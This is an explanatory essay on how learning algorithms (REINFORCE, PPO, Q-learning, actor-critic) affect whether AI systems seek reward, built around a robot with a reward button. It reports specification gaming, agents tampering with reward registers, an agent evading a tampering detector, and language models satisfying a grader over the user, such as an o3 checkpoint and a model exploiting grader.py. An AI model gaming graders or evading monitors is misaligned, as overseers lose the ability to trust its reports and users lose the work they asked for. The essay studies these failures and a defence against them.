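# How the learning algorithm and architecture affect whether an AI seeks reward for its own sake

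## What reward-seeking means and where reward enters a learning system

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. The system tries things, receives scores, and over many attempts does more of whatever scored well. Nobody shows it the correct action, whereas in supervised learning a program learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build strong players of backgammon and Go, and AI companies now use it on large language models, for instance by scoring the code a model writes.

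The number is called the reward. AI safety researchers disagree about what a capable system trained this way ends up pursuing. It might pursue the reward itself, or it might pursue the things that happened to earn reward during training, such as a tidy room or a won game. In most situations both goals lead to the same behaviour, since the system gets the reward for a tidy room by tidying it. They lead to different behaviour when the system can get the reward without tidying. Which goal the system ends up with depends partly on how it learns and decides, because learning algorithms use the reward in quite different ways, and in some of them the part that chooses actions never receives it.

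### The parts of a reinforcement learner

The *policy* is the part of a system that maps what it observes to what it does. It may be a lookup table or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights). The *reward signal* is the number that scores behaviour during training, and the *reward function* is the rule or program that computes this number from a situation or an output. For language models, the process outside the model that scores its outputs is usually called the *grader*. It may be a set of software tests, a human, or another model.

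A reward function is a mathematical object, but *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that in practice it is typically a computer program running on a nearby machine, fed by sensors and sometimes updated by users. The paper therefore distinguishes the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the *observed* reward, which is the number the agent actually receives. Most of the problems in this subject come from differences between the two.

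Training usually runs in *episodes*, such as one game or one coding task. Within an episode an action can pay off late, so algorithms often credit it with the *return*, the sum of the rewards from that moment on, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away contributes 8.1 to the return. A *value function*, or *critic*, is a learned estimate of the expected return from a situation. A chess position can have a high value even though it gives no immediate reward, because it tends to lead to wins.

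The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats *model-free* versus *model-based* as the first fundamental distinction among these algorithms. A model-based agent has a model of its environment, either learned or given, and can plan by using it to predict the results of its actions. A model-free agent has no such model and learns from the outcomes of its own trials, either by adjusting the policy directly or by estimating values and acting on them. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) divides the main single-agent methods into value-based, policy-based and model-based ones, but real systems often mix them.

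*A Re-classification of Information Seeking Tasks and Their Computational Solutions* (2019) remarks that "model" is an overused word in machine learning. In model-based reinforcement learning, it means the component that predicts the next state of the environment, and sometimes also the reward function. The distinction matters here because an agent that can predict the consequences of its actions still needs a way to judge which consequences are better, and designers can provide this in several ways.

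"Reward model" is a worse term because it has two established meanings. In work on language models, it usually means a grader, a separate network trained on human judgements to score outputs. In work on agents, it can also mean a component inside the agent that estimates what reward a situation would bring. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests using such an estimator for agents that see their true reward only occasionally. A policy shaped by a grader may contain no representation of reward, whereas an agent with an internal estimator has one and may consult it before every action. Below, "grader" means the external process and "reward predictor" means the component inside the agent.

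### A robot with a button

The discussion below uses one toy example. A robot works in a room with some trash, a bin and a button. Its builders want the trash in the bin. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each piece of trash it puts in the bin and 0 for idling. The button is wired to the counter that issues the reward, and pressing it gives the robot a reward of 10.

Everitt and colleagues would call 10 the observed reward for a press. The intended reward is presumably zero, since a press leaves the trash on the floor. To predict what the robot will do, we also need to know whether it has ever pressed the button, whether it can work out what a press would do, and what role the three numbers play when it picks an action.

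### Gaming the score and tampering with it

A system can earn a high score without doing the job in two ways. In the first, *specification gaming*, it finds an unintended solution and leaves the scoring process alone. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting green blocks along the track circled the same few blocks and never finished the race. Anthropic describes the equivalent in language models as satisfying the letter of the training but not its spirit. Our robot would be gaming its specification if it tipped out the bin and collected the same trash again.

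*Reward tampering* means influencing the process that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish interference with the reward function itself (its code, or the feedback that trains it) from interference with the information that reaches it. Pressing a reward button is tampering, and so is holding a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera that counts the trash. The older term *wireheading* largely overlaps with reward tampering and mostly refers to agents that seize their own reward signal or its inputs. One of the real examples Everitt and colleagues give is a 1954 experiment in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing a button that stimulated it until they forgot to eat and sleep.

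The border between specification gaming and reward tampering is less clear than the definitions suggest. In one example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover its hand between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. They classify this as specification gaming, but it is tampering with the input if the evaluator's view counts as part of the scoring process. They also treat tampering as one of the challenges within specification gaming, whereas Everitt and colleagues define tampering to exclude gaming. The looser term *reward hacking* often covers both.

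Reward-seeking concerns why a system games or tampers with its reward, and the behaviour alone is weak evidence of the motive. The boat could circle its green blocks without having any internal representation of points. A robot that bumped into the button by accident would have tampered with its reward without seeking anything. Conversely, a thorough reward-seeker that couldn't reach the button might bin trash all day because doing so earns reward.

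### Two kinds of reward-seeking and two tests for it

*Intrinsic* reward-seeking, which many authors call terminal, is the pursuit of reward as an end in itself. *Instrumental* reward-seeking is the pursuit of reward as a means to something else. For example, a language model might aim for high scores during training because low scores would lead its developers to modify it, which would interfere with some other objective it has. Everitt and colleagues use "instrumental" differently when they write of an "instrumental goal" to tamper, because the agent in their analysis is already maximising reward and tampers as a means to that end.

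How would one tell whether a system seeks reward at all? Two tests are in use, and they pick out different systems.

The strict definition comes from Alex Turner, a researcher who argues that policy-gradient training does not in general produce agents devoted to reward. Under this definition, an agent seeks reward if it reliably chooses reward over doing the task when it can't have both. Suppose the robot can either press the live button for reward and leave the trash, or bin the trash while the reward counter is switched off. A reward-seeker in the strict sense would press the button. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so the agent need not represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it.

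That definition doesn't say how wide a range of choices "reliably" has to cover. A robot trained for months to press one red button for reward would presumably press it in the room where it was trained. In a building where the reward comes from a lever, it might still look for something red. Whether the robot was seeking reward or only red buttons depends on which choices the test includes.

The broad test comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour is causally sensitive to its beliefs about what the grader prefers. The test is to change those beliefs and see whether the behaviour changes too. With two copies of the robot, we could convince one that the counter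 rewards paper while the owners want cans collected, and convince the other of the reverse. If each copy collects what it thinks the counter rewards, the robot is a reward-seeker in the broad sense. Each copy must believe that the owners want the opposite of what the counter rewards, because otherwise a robot that only wanted to please its owners might switch too, taking what the counter rewards as a hint about what they want.

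By this definition, reward-seeking comes in degrees and can vary by situation. The same model might reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat. "Grader" also includes graders outside training, such as the scorer of a safety evaluation or a monitor watching a deployed model.

A system can pass either test and fail the other. The robot that presses its red button from blind habit may pass the strict test in its own room but fail the broad one, because Højmark and colleagues require that the system represent the grader and act on its beliefs about the grader. They exclude the boat for the same reason. A model can also pass the broad test and fail the strict one, if it follows the grader's taste on a small matter, such as which quotation marks to use in its code, but would not abandon the task for a score. A system that passes the broad test may therefore still care a good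 deal about the task.

The broad test also does not separate intrinsic from instrumental seeking, as Højmark and colleagues note. While a grader is watching, a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid modification both adjust their behavior to what they believe the grader rewards. The strict test also fails to separate them if the instrumental seeker has enough to gain, because both models will then give up the task for the reward. Telling them apart would require removing the benefits that reward brings. An intrinsic seeker would still pursue the score, but an instrumental seeker would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that can no longer affect its goals.

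Reward-seeking systems can differ in which reward they seek. In the standard case, a system wants high reward on the current episode, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. An episode need not match a conversation. If a model does a job and then earns a separate reward for admitting its mistakes, the admission is its own episode. The same essay describes close relatives of the standard case, including a system that cares only about the return on its present action and one that cares about being selected for deployment, even if that means getting less reward. When training gives a single undiscounted reward at the end, as is common for language models, the return on every action equals the reward on the episode, so a system that seeks return on its present action behaves just like one that seeks reward on the episode.

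### Three things "natural" can mean

People often say that reward-seeking is the natural result of reinforcement learning. This could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The strongest claim is that reward-seeking is *built in by the design*. This holds when the procedure that picks actions explicitly ranks them by expected reward, which one can check by reading the algorithm. Everitt and colleagues apply the term "RL agent" to any agent that optimises a reward signal, so the claim is true by definition for the agents they analyse, but not necessarily for every system trained by reinforcement learning. The textbook phrase that an agent's goal is to maximise reward describes the problem the engineers have posed, and a trained network may have solved that problem without seeking reward.

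A weaker claim is that reward-seeking is *favoured by training*, meaning that training tends to produce it although nothing in the design requires it. Redwood Research makes this claim when it calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis. It argues that wanting reward is one simple goal that applies in every training task, so training may reinforce it more widely than a goal useful in only some of them. A reward-seeker also doesn't need to reason that getting reward now serves a long-term plan, and such reasoning could fade if training never makes use of it. Redwood Research grants that such systems are far from certain to arise. When the grader rewards exactly what the designers intended, a reward-seeker and a well-meaning system behave identically, so the training score can't favour either one. Whatever does favour one has to come from elsewhere, such as flaws in the grader or a bias of the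 learning process towards simple goals.

The weakest claim is that reward-seeking is possible. Everitt and colleagues defend something like this when they observe that humans can see how a tampering exploit would raise an agent's reward, so there is no principled reason why an advanced system designed to maximise reward could not see it too. That seems right, but we can't infer from it how often to expect such systems.

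### Where reward can enter

Which of these claims is true of a given system depends a good deal on where the reward goes after the reward function computes it.

| Where reward enters | What the system does with it | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Only the weight update | Training uses the number to make rewarded actions more likely; the policy never receives it as input | After binning trash, the robot becomes more likely to bin trash |
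| A critic | A learned estimate stores how much future reward tends to follow from a situation | If the robot has pressed the button before, standing next to it has a high stored value |
| A planner's objective | The agent predicts the result of each action and picks the one with the most predicted reward | The robot compares 1, 0 and 10 before it moves |
| A learned reward predictor | A component inside the agent estimates the reward of situations, including imagined ones | The estimate for a press depends on what the predictor has learned so far |
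| The agent's observations | The reward, or information about how the grader computes it, is part of the input | A display on the wall shows the running score |

A system can fit more than one row. A planner may get its objective from a learned reward predictor, and many systems that adjust a policy directly also train a critic to help.

Observations are the easiest entry to overlook, because a system can receive reward through them without anyone having designed it to. Amodei and colleagues note that an agent learning an Atari game could rely almost entirely on the score shown on the screen, and they imagine a variant in which the agent can change the displayed score without changing the real one. A language model that never receives its reward as a number can still read a description of how it is graded, or the grading code itself. In one test by Højmark and colleagues, the user asks for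 an odd number while metadata in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones, and a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model disregarded the user to satisfy the grader. In another case, a model found a file called grader.py in its working directory and added an irrelevant pattern to its code because the file checked for it.

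## Policy gradients: reward changes the policy but is never shown to it

In their plain form, policy-gradient algorithms use the reward only to update the policy's weights. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Its derivation takes only a few lines.

### Deriving the update

Suppose the robot makes a single choice. Its policy gives each action a the probability π_θ(a), where θ stands for all the weights of the network, and the action earns the reward R(a). The average reward under this policy is

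J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a)·R(a)

Training should move the weights in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the rewards, because the reward function computes those outside the network. The gradient therefore acts only on π:

∇J = Σ_a R(a)·∇π_θ(a)

Computing this sum would require the reward of every action, including actions the robot has never tried. REINFORCE avoids that with an identity from calculus, ∇π = π·∇log π, which turns the sum into an average over the actions the policy actually takes:

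∇J = Σ_a π_θ(a)·R(a)·∇log π_θ(a) = E[R(a)·∇log π_θ(a)]

Now the training program can estimate the gradient by letting the robot act and recording what happens. Longer episodes work the same way. The probability of a whole sequence of events is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on θ, so they drop out. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so each action needs only the return from that step on, G_t, and the update is

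θ ← θ + α·G_t·∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

where α is a small step size. The term ∇log π is the direction in which to change the weights to make this action more likely in this situation, and one can compute it without knowing the reward. The return is a single number that sets how far to move, or, if it is negative, how far to move the other way. The policy has no input for it. If the engineers rewrote the reward function from scratch and it still produced the same numbers, every update would be the same.

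Engineers usually subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, from the return. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the expected update unchanged, because the average of ∇log π over the policy's own actions is zero (Σ π·∇log π = Σ ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1). With the average reward as the baseline, training makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.

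Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, keeps this structure. It uses a critic as the baseline, and it reuses each batch of experience for several updates while limiting how far they can go. For every recorded action it takes the ratio ρ of the action's new probability to its old one, and it maximises the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)

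Here A, the *advantage*, is roughly the return minus the critic's estimate, and ε is typically 0.2. Once a better-than-average action has become 20% more likely, its term no longer contributes to the gradient. The reward still enters the update only as a multiplier, through A. However, the policy and the critic often share most of their layers, so training the critic to predict returns also shapes features that the policy uses. Information about expected reward can reach the policy this way, even though the reward is not one of its inputs.

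Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, describes training from the model's side as waking up in an environment with no memories, taking some actions, falling unconscious, and waking again slightly altered. Ringer compares reinforcement learning to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding from the ones that do, without giving any of them a biscuit. Ringer thinks this is more accurate than the common comparison to rewarding a dog with a biscuit for sitting. The breeding comparison is helpful but inexact, since a policy-gradient learner changes one network in small steps and does not choose among a hundred finished ones.

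### The robot's three actions

Suppose the policy is a *softmax*: it holds a score z_a for each action, called a logit, and gives each action a probability proportional to e^{z_a}. Putting this into the formula for ∇J gives the expected push on each logit:

∂J/∂z_a = π(a)·(R(a) − R̄)

where R̄ is the average reward under the current policy. Say the robot starts out binning trash 20% of the time and pressing the button one time in a million, and otherwise idles. Its average reward is then about 0.2.

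| Action | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin trash | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Idle | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.16 |
| Press button | 0.000001 | 10 | 9.8 | 0.00001 |

A press gives ten times as much reward as binning, but training reinforces binning about 16,000 times as strongly, because reinforcement is proportional to how often the robot already takes the action.

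Real training estimates the expected push from samples, and in 10,000 attempts there is only about a 1% chance that the robot presses the button at all. In the other 99% of runs, no update ever uses the reward of 10 for pressing it. A press also becomes less likely as training goes on, because binning trash takes probability away from every other action. By the time the robot bins trash 99% of the time, the chance of a press on each attempt has fallen to about one in four million.

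If we follow the exact gradient for this policy, it instead comes to favour the button after roughly 300 million steps at a step size of 1. The push towards the button is tiny but always positive, because binning alone can't raise the average reward to 10. The chance of a press first falls to about four in ten billion, then starts to climb. Once presses have raised the average reward above 1, binning is worse than average and training pushes it down.

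Although the algorithm climbs towards maximum reward, a robot trained with it will probably keep binning trash.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that agents trained this way will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. A note from 2023 limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner thinks the word "reward" is misleading because it suggests something pleasant that any agent would want, and proposes "cognition-updater" instead.

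A policy gradient update strengthens the computations that led to reward. In Turner's example, you eat pizza with friends, and your brain strengthens the thoughts that got you there, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. If you had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, your brain would have strengthened that thought, and with enough repetition you would come to care about reward for its own sake.

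For policy gradients, it is roughly right that reward reinforces the computations that ran before it, since the gradient runs through the parts of the network that produced the action. But this is incomplete, because training also makes a network with random weights competent, and such a network contains no useful computations to strengthen. In November 2022 Turner withdrew the general claim, and he now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The essay does maintain that it is easier to build on concepts a network already has. On this view, a network without thoughts about reward could still develop them, but would be more likely to develop something else.

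The next premise is that early in training, the relevant computations concern the task. While the robot is binning trash, its network is presumably processing the trash, the bin and the position of its gripper. One objection is that the robot might also think that binning trash leads to reward. Turner replies that in a blue room, the robot could equally well think that binning trash leads to a blue wall, yet nobody expects training to produce a robot that seeks blue walls.

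That is a claim about what networks tend to represent, and the derivation doesn't settle it. It seems plausible for a robot that starts from random weights and can't see its counter. It is much less plausible for a language model, which was trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, as Turner has since conceded. It could also be false for a network that learns to track its own reward during training.

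The last premise concerns a robot clever enough to understand the button. Turner argues that by then it cares about getting trash into the bin. It can foresee that pressing the button would trigger an update that makes it press more, and that it would then bin little trash, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, does not want to become a person who cares only about stimulation.

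This step requires the robot to have a goal that extends into the future, an accurate idea of how training would change it, and enough control over its own exploration to act on that idea. Foresight helps only by keeping the robot from pressing the button. If the robot does press it, the update will reinforce pressing, regardless of what the robot thought about doing so.

Turner's conclusion is more modest than the essay's title suggests. Turner expects intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary values around reward, as many people seem to, and doesn't rule out agents that value reward strongly, but denies that they are the default.

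### Doesn't training select for reward-seekers?

Turner argues that selecting for something does not in general produce a system that wants it. Turner is responding to the most common objection, that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects for high reward and such systems will get the most of it. The same reasoning would predict that animals want to pass on as many copies of their genes as possible, since evolution selected them for that. But animals want food, sex and status, and have hardly any interest in gene counts.

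That shows only that the inference can fail. Turner replies more specifically that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Then every update that favours getting reward also favours reaching the goal and reaching red things. An agent pursuing any of the three would earn the same reward, so selection gives reward-seekers no advantage.

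Ringer describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which this happened. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as going to the coin throughout training.

The reply holds only if reward always accompanies the intended result, and real reward signals are rarely that reliable. Suppose the robot's counter misses trash that lands at the back of the bin. A robot that attends to what the counter registers will drop its trash at the front and earn slightly more reward than one that only wants a clean floor. It doesn't need unusual exploration to find this discrepancy, because it runs into it every day. If such flaws are widespread in graders, training does favour systems that track the grader.

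But it also favours a robot with a habit of dropping trash at the front. For any single flaw in the grader, there is a habit that earns just as much as wanting reward. Wanting reward gains an advantage when the flaws are many and varied, because one general aim then handles cases that would otherwise need many separate habits. Turner's essay partly anticipates this point. In a broad curriculum, with mazes one day and sonnets the next, Turner grants that every task could reinforce thoughts about reward, while task-specific thoughts are reinforced only by their own task. Redwood Research relies on the same mechanism when it argues that training may favour reward-seeking. Turner adds that a broad curriculum selects just as hard for agents that do all the rewarded activities. That seems right where the grader is accurate, and less so where it has many faults.

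A further difficulty for the selection argument is that training may be unable to reach a model that would earn high reward. Ringer writes that reinforcement learning will obviously put selection pressure towards a model whose internal goal closely tracks the reward. A commenter on *Models Don't Get Reward* disagreed, saying that it depends on which models lie nearby in the space of possible weights. If every small step towards the reward-seeker lowers the reward, training can't reach it. Nobody knows how often this happens in large networks, but the possibility means we can't tell which of two hypothetical systems training will find just by comparing their final scores.

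### The convergence theorems and the early press

Another objection is that certain algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward eventually, which in the robot's room means pressing the button. Turner's example is value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to the ones that lead to it. If cocaine on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, its value will eventually pass back to your current situation, and the optimal policy is to go and get it.

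Turner replies that the theorems don't apply to realistic agents, because they require the learner to try every action, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. The shape of the objective is a second obstacle for policy gradients. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (2024) gives concavity, or a slightly weaker version of it, as the condition under which policy gradients find the global maximum. That roughly means the objective has a single hill. A neural network's objective usually doesn't have this shape, so training can stop on a lower hill.

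The reply is convincing for a robot in a building, but less so for software that trains in simulation, where an agent can take hundreds of millions of steps and restart whenever it dies. How much of the space the agent explores depends on the training setup, so no general argument can settle it in advance.

If the robot bumps into the button early on, before it cares about anything, training will make it more likely to press the button again. Turner accepts this and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what it does. This is sensible advice, but it is needed because the algorithm itself offers no protection, so safety depends on whoever designs the robot's environment.

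One accidental press would not usually make pressing common. In the robot's case, a single press with a step size of 0.1 raises the button's logit by about 0.98 and lowers the other two, which raises the chance of another press from one in a million to about five in a million. PPO's clipping would stop pushing the chance up once it reached about 1.2 in a million. The danger arises in setups where presses happen often enough for the increases to compound.

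### Agents that could move their own reward

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world that has no protected channel for reward. The feedback is stored in *registers*, which are pairs of blocks in the same room as the agent, and the distance between the two blocks encodes the value. An agent that moves a block therefore changes its own reward. Moving the offset block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the base block corrupts all later ones.

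*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trained a range of model-free agents on its main task, in which the agent walks around collecting apples. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. The paper counted an episode as tampering if the number in the register ever differed by more than 10 from the number the feedback program had written there.

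| Agent | Learning method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof reward | Value-based | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward through registers | Value-based | 78% | 1.0 |
| Same, with a tampering detector | Value-based | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval through registers | PPO | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval through registers | PPO | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent that learned from rewards in the registers went straight to the blocks, moved them and ignored the apples. Its observed returns were several hundred times larger than normal. Uesato and colleagues also trained a neural network to detect tampering. Its output counted as a penalty, and a confident detection ended the episode. When they tested the detector on a tampering agent it had not seen before, it caught every episode in which tampering occurred. An agent that trained against the detector still evaded it by turning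 back and forth between the two blocks and nudging each a little at a time. This agent tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off in 46% of episodes.

These figures come from Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action and pick the action with the highest estimate. The figures show that a model-free agent can learn to tamper without being able to plan it, but they don't show what policy gradients do. The PPO agents, which were trained with a policy-gradient method, learned from a different kind of feedback.

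The feedback was *approval*, a score for how good an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account. The scores came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards and had no specific mechanism for recognising or punishing tampering. Because approval already covers the future, the agents had a discount factor of 0 and maximised only the next score. The ordinary PPO agent tampered in 18% of episodes. The agent with tamper-proof rewards disturbed the registers by accident in 6%, so the ordinary agent's excess was about 12 percentage points.

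Uesato and colleagues report that approval agents tampered when their route to the apples took them past a register. In one recorded run, an agent gathered apples until it met a register, threw it to get a high reading, then carried on with the task. This supports the calculation for the robot, in which once the policy samples an action that inflates its score, the update reinforces that action. It is weak evidence of reward-seeking in either of the senses defined earlier, because with a discount factor of 0 the agents had no incentive to go looking for a register, and a reflex of grabbing nearby blocks would look the same as a desire for high readings. Kumar and colleagues also say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the registers intact. Unlike our robot, agents in REALab receive the register readings in their observations, so the policy could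 also see the feedback.

The agent reached the registers easily while exploring because they were ordinary objects in the room. Kumar and colleagues point out that the size of an agent's actions also matters. A robot that controls individual joints needs a long and unlikely sequence of movements to press a button. A robot that chooses instructions such as "go and press that", which a lower-level controller carries out, can press it with a single choice.

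### Removing the push towards the button

*Decoupled approval*, the method in the last row of the table, removes the reinforcement for tampering by changing one line of the algorithm. At each step the agent independently draws two actions from its policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, called the *query*. The update uses only the query.

Suppose a supervisor scores the robot's proposals, and the button adds 10 to the next score. An ordinary approval learner that presses the button gets the extra 10 for pressing it. A decoupled learner gets the extra 10 for whichever action it asked about, usually idling or binning. That action gets a spurious boost, but over many steps every action gets the same average bonus per query, so the bonus doesn't change which action scores highest.

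In symbols, let δ(s,k) be the true approval for query k in situation s, and let c be the distortion that the executed action causes. The expected update is

E[(δ(s,k) + c)·∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s,k)·∇log π(k|s)] + E[c]·E[∇log π(k|s)]

The split on the right is valid because the agent drew the two actions independently. The last factor is zero for the same reason that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. This leaves the update the agent would have received if tampering were impossible.

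Uesato and colleagues also tested the method on small artificial problems. In one, the good action had a true approval of 1, and the other had a true approval of 0 but added 10 to the observed score. Over 100 runs from random starting points, the decoupled policy-gradient learner favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 95 runs, while the ordinary approval learner did so in none. Most of the decoupled learner's failures came from starting points where it hardly ever tried the good action. On 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten situations and four actions each, the decoupled learner reached at least 80% of the approver's return every time, while the ordinary one did so on 35% of the problems.

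The proof assumes that tampering shifts the score by the same amount whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score specifically for queries about those same actions. If the robot could persuade its supervisor that pressing buttons is an excellent use of its time, asking about button-pressing would earn a higher score than asking about anything else, and the update would push the robot towards pressing the button again.

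## Critics and value functions: storing an estimate of future reward

REINFORCE uses each reward to adjust the policy and then discards it. Many other reinforcement learners store estimates of how much reward tends to follow from a situation, and some use those estimates every time they choose an action. Estimated reward then influences their decisions much more directly, which might make them more likely to seek reward for its own sake. Whether it does depends on what the estimates are assigned to and on what the learning rule assumes about the agent's future actions.

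### Learning from the next estimate

A simple way to learn the value of a situation is to wait until the episode ends, add up the rewards, and move the estimate towards the total. *Temporal-difference learning* doesn't wait. After every step it compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new situation s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

The part in brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, which neuroscientists also use to model learning in the brain. Suppose the robot values the doorway at 4, takes a step that earns no reward, and arrives somewhere it values at 6. With γ = 0.9, this step suggests the doorway is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the error is 1.4. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate for the doorway rises to 4.7, even though the robot received no reward. Over many steps, value spreads backwards from the moments that earn reward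 to the situations that lead to them.

To choose between actions, an agent can store an estimate Q(s,a) for each action in each situation. *Q-learning* updates it like this:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α·[r + γ·max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)]

*Sarsa*, whose name spells out the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, changes one term:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimate. Sarsa instead uses the action a′ that the agent takes next, even if it is random. With both methods, the agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from a small share of random actions for exploration.

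### What the robot stores after pressing the button

The robot is in the middle of the room, with the bin on one side and the button on the other. It has already learned that binning trash is worth 1, so going to the bin is worth 0.9. Its estimate for anything involving the button is still 0.

Eventually, a few random moves take the robot to the button and it presses it. The reward is 10 and the episode ends, so the error is 10, and with a step size of 0.5 the estimate for pressing rises from 0 to 5. The estimate for walking to the button is still 0, because the robot last updated it before pressing the button. The next time the robot wanders over, that estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. This is higher than 0.9, so from then on the robot heads for the button whenever it isn't exploring.

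One accidental press of the button hardly changed the policy-gradient robot's behavior. The Q-learner also has to find the button first, but its behavior changed completely after two visits, because it takes whichever action has the highest estimated future reward, even if the difference is small.

The robot has stored a value of 5 for "at the button, press". If the engineers unplug the button and stop training, that value doesn't change, so the robot keeps walking over and pressing the button even though doing so no longer brings any reward.

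A neural network has no separate entry for each situation, so its value estimates depend on the features it represents. Suppose the estimate for pressing an object is the sum of a weight for "red" and a weight for "round", both starting at 0. Each update changes the weight of every feature present by the step size times the error. With a step size of 0.25, one press of the red, round button raises both weights to 2.5, so the estimate for the button is again 5. A square red fire alarm now has an estimate of 2.5, which is higher than the estimate for binning trash, so the robot sets off the alarm. It ignores a square grey switch that would give a reward of 10, because the estimate for the switch is still 0.

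If the network had a feature for "this is wired to the counter", that feature could also gain value, and the value would carry over to the grey switch. A value learner could come to seek reward in general this way, but only if the network represents something like reward and that feature gets enough of the credit. Turner's argument about policy gradients also depends on what the network represents.

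A Q-learner comes close to being a reward-seeker by design, because it ranks its actions by a number that training pulls towards expected reward. It also passes the strict test by pressing the live button. But if someone unplugs the button and switches the bin's counter back on, the Q-learner will still press the button unless training has taught it to distinguish the two situations. Its estimates come from past reward, which is a good guide to present reward only where things haven't changed.

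### Critics that act and critics that only train

In Q-learning, the critic's value estimates determine which action the system takes, so errors in those estimates directly affect its behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from offline training, where a system learns from a fixed set of recordings. The critic extrapolates badly and predicts a high value for actions that the recordings don't cover, so the policy picks those actions based on predicted reward that has never been received.

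*Actor-critic* methods separate the two jobs. The actor is a policy like the one in REINFORCE, and the critic's error takes the place of the return in its update:

θ ← θ + α·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]·∇log π(a|s)

With a critic, training reinforces an action that leads to a state with a high estimated value, before any reward has arrived. PPO works roughly this way, though it usually averages prediction errors over several steps. After training, engineers can discard the critic and run the actor alone. The actor keeps the behavior that the critic helped to shape, along with any layers the two shared, but it chooses actions without using the critic's value estimates.

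Some training methods don't use a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm for training language models, samples several attempts at the same task and scores each relative to the group.

### CoinRun's actor and critic learned different things

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was an actor-critic system, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) examined the actor and the critic separately in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which was next to the end wall during training, and no other reward.

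The coin did not discernibly affect the critic's output, even though the critic is trained to predict reward. Langosco and colleagues compared its output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view, and found that the value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere.

Then they made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value just before the wall, where the coin used to be. An agent steering by those values would have stopped there or come back, but the actor reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, so neither was following the coin or reward itself.

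Both had learned something that predicted reward perfectly in training, so training did not correct them. When just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

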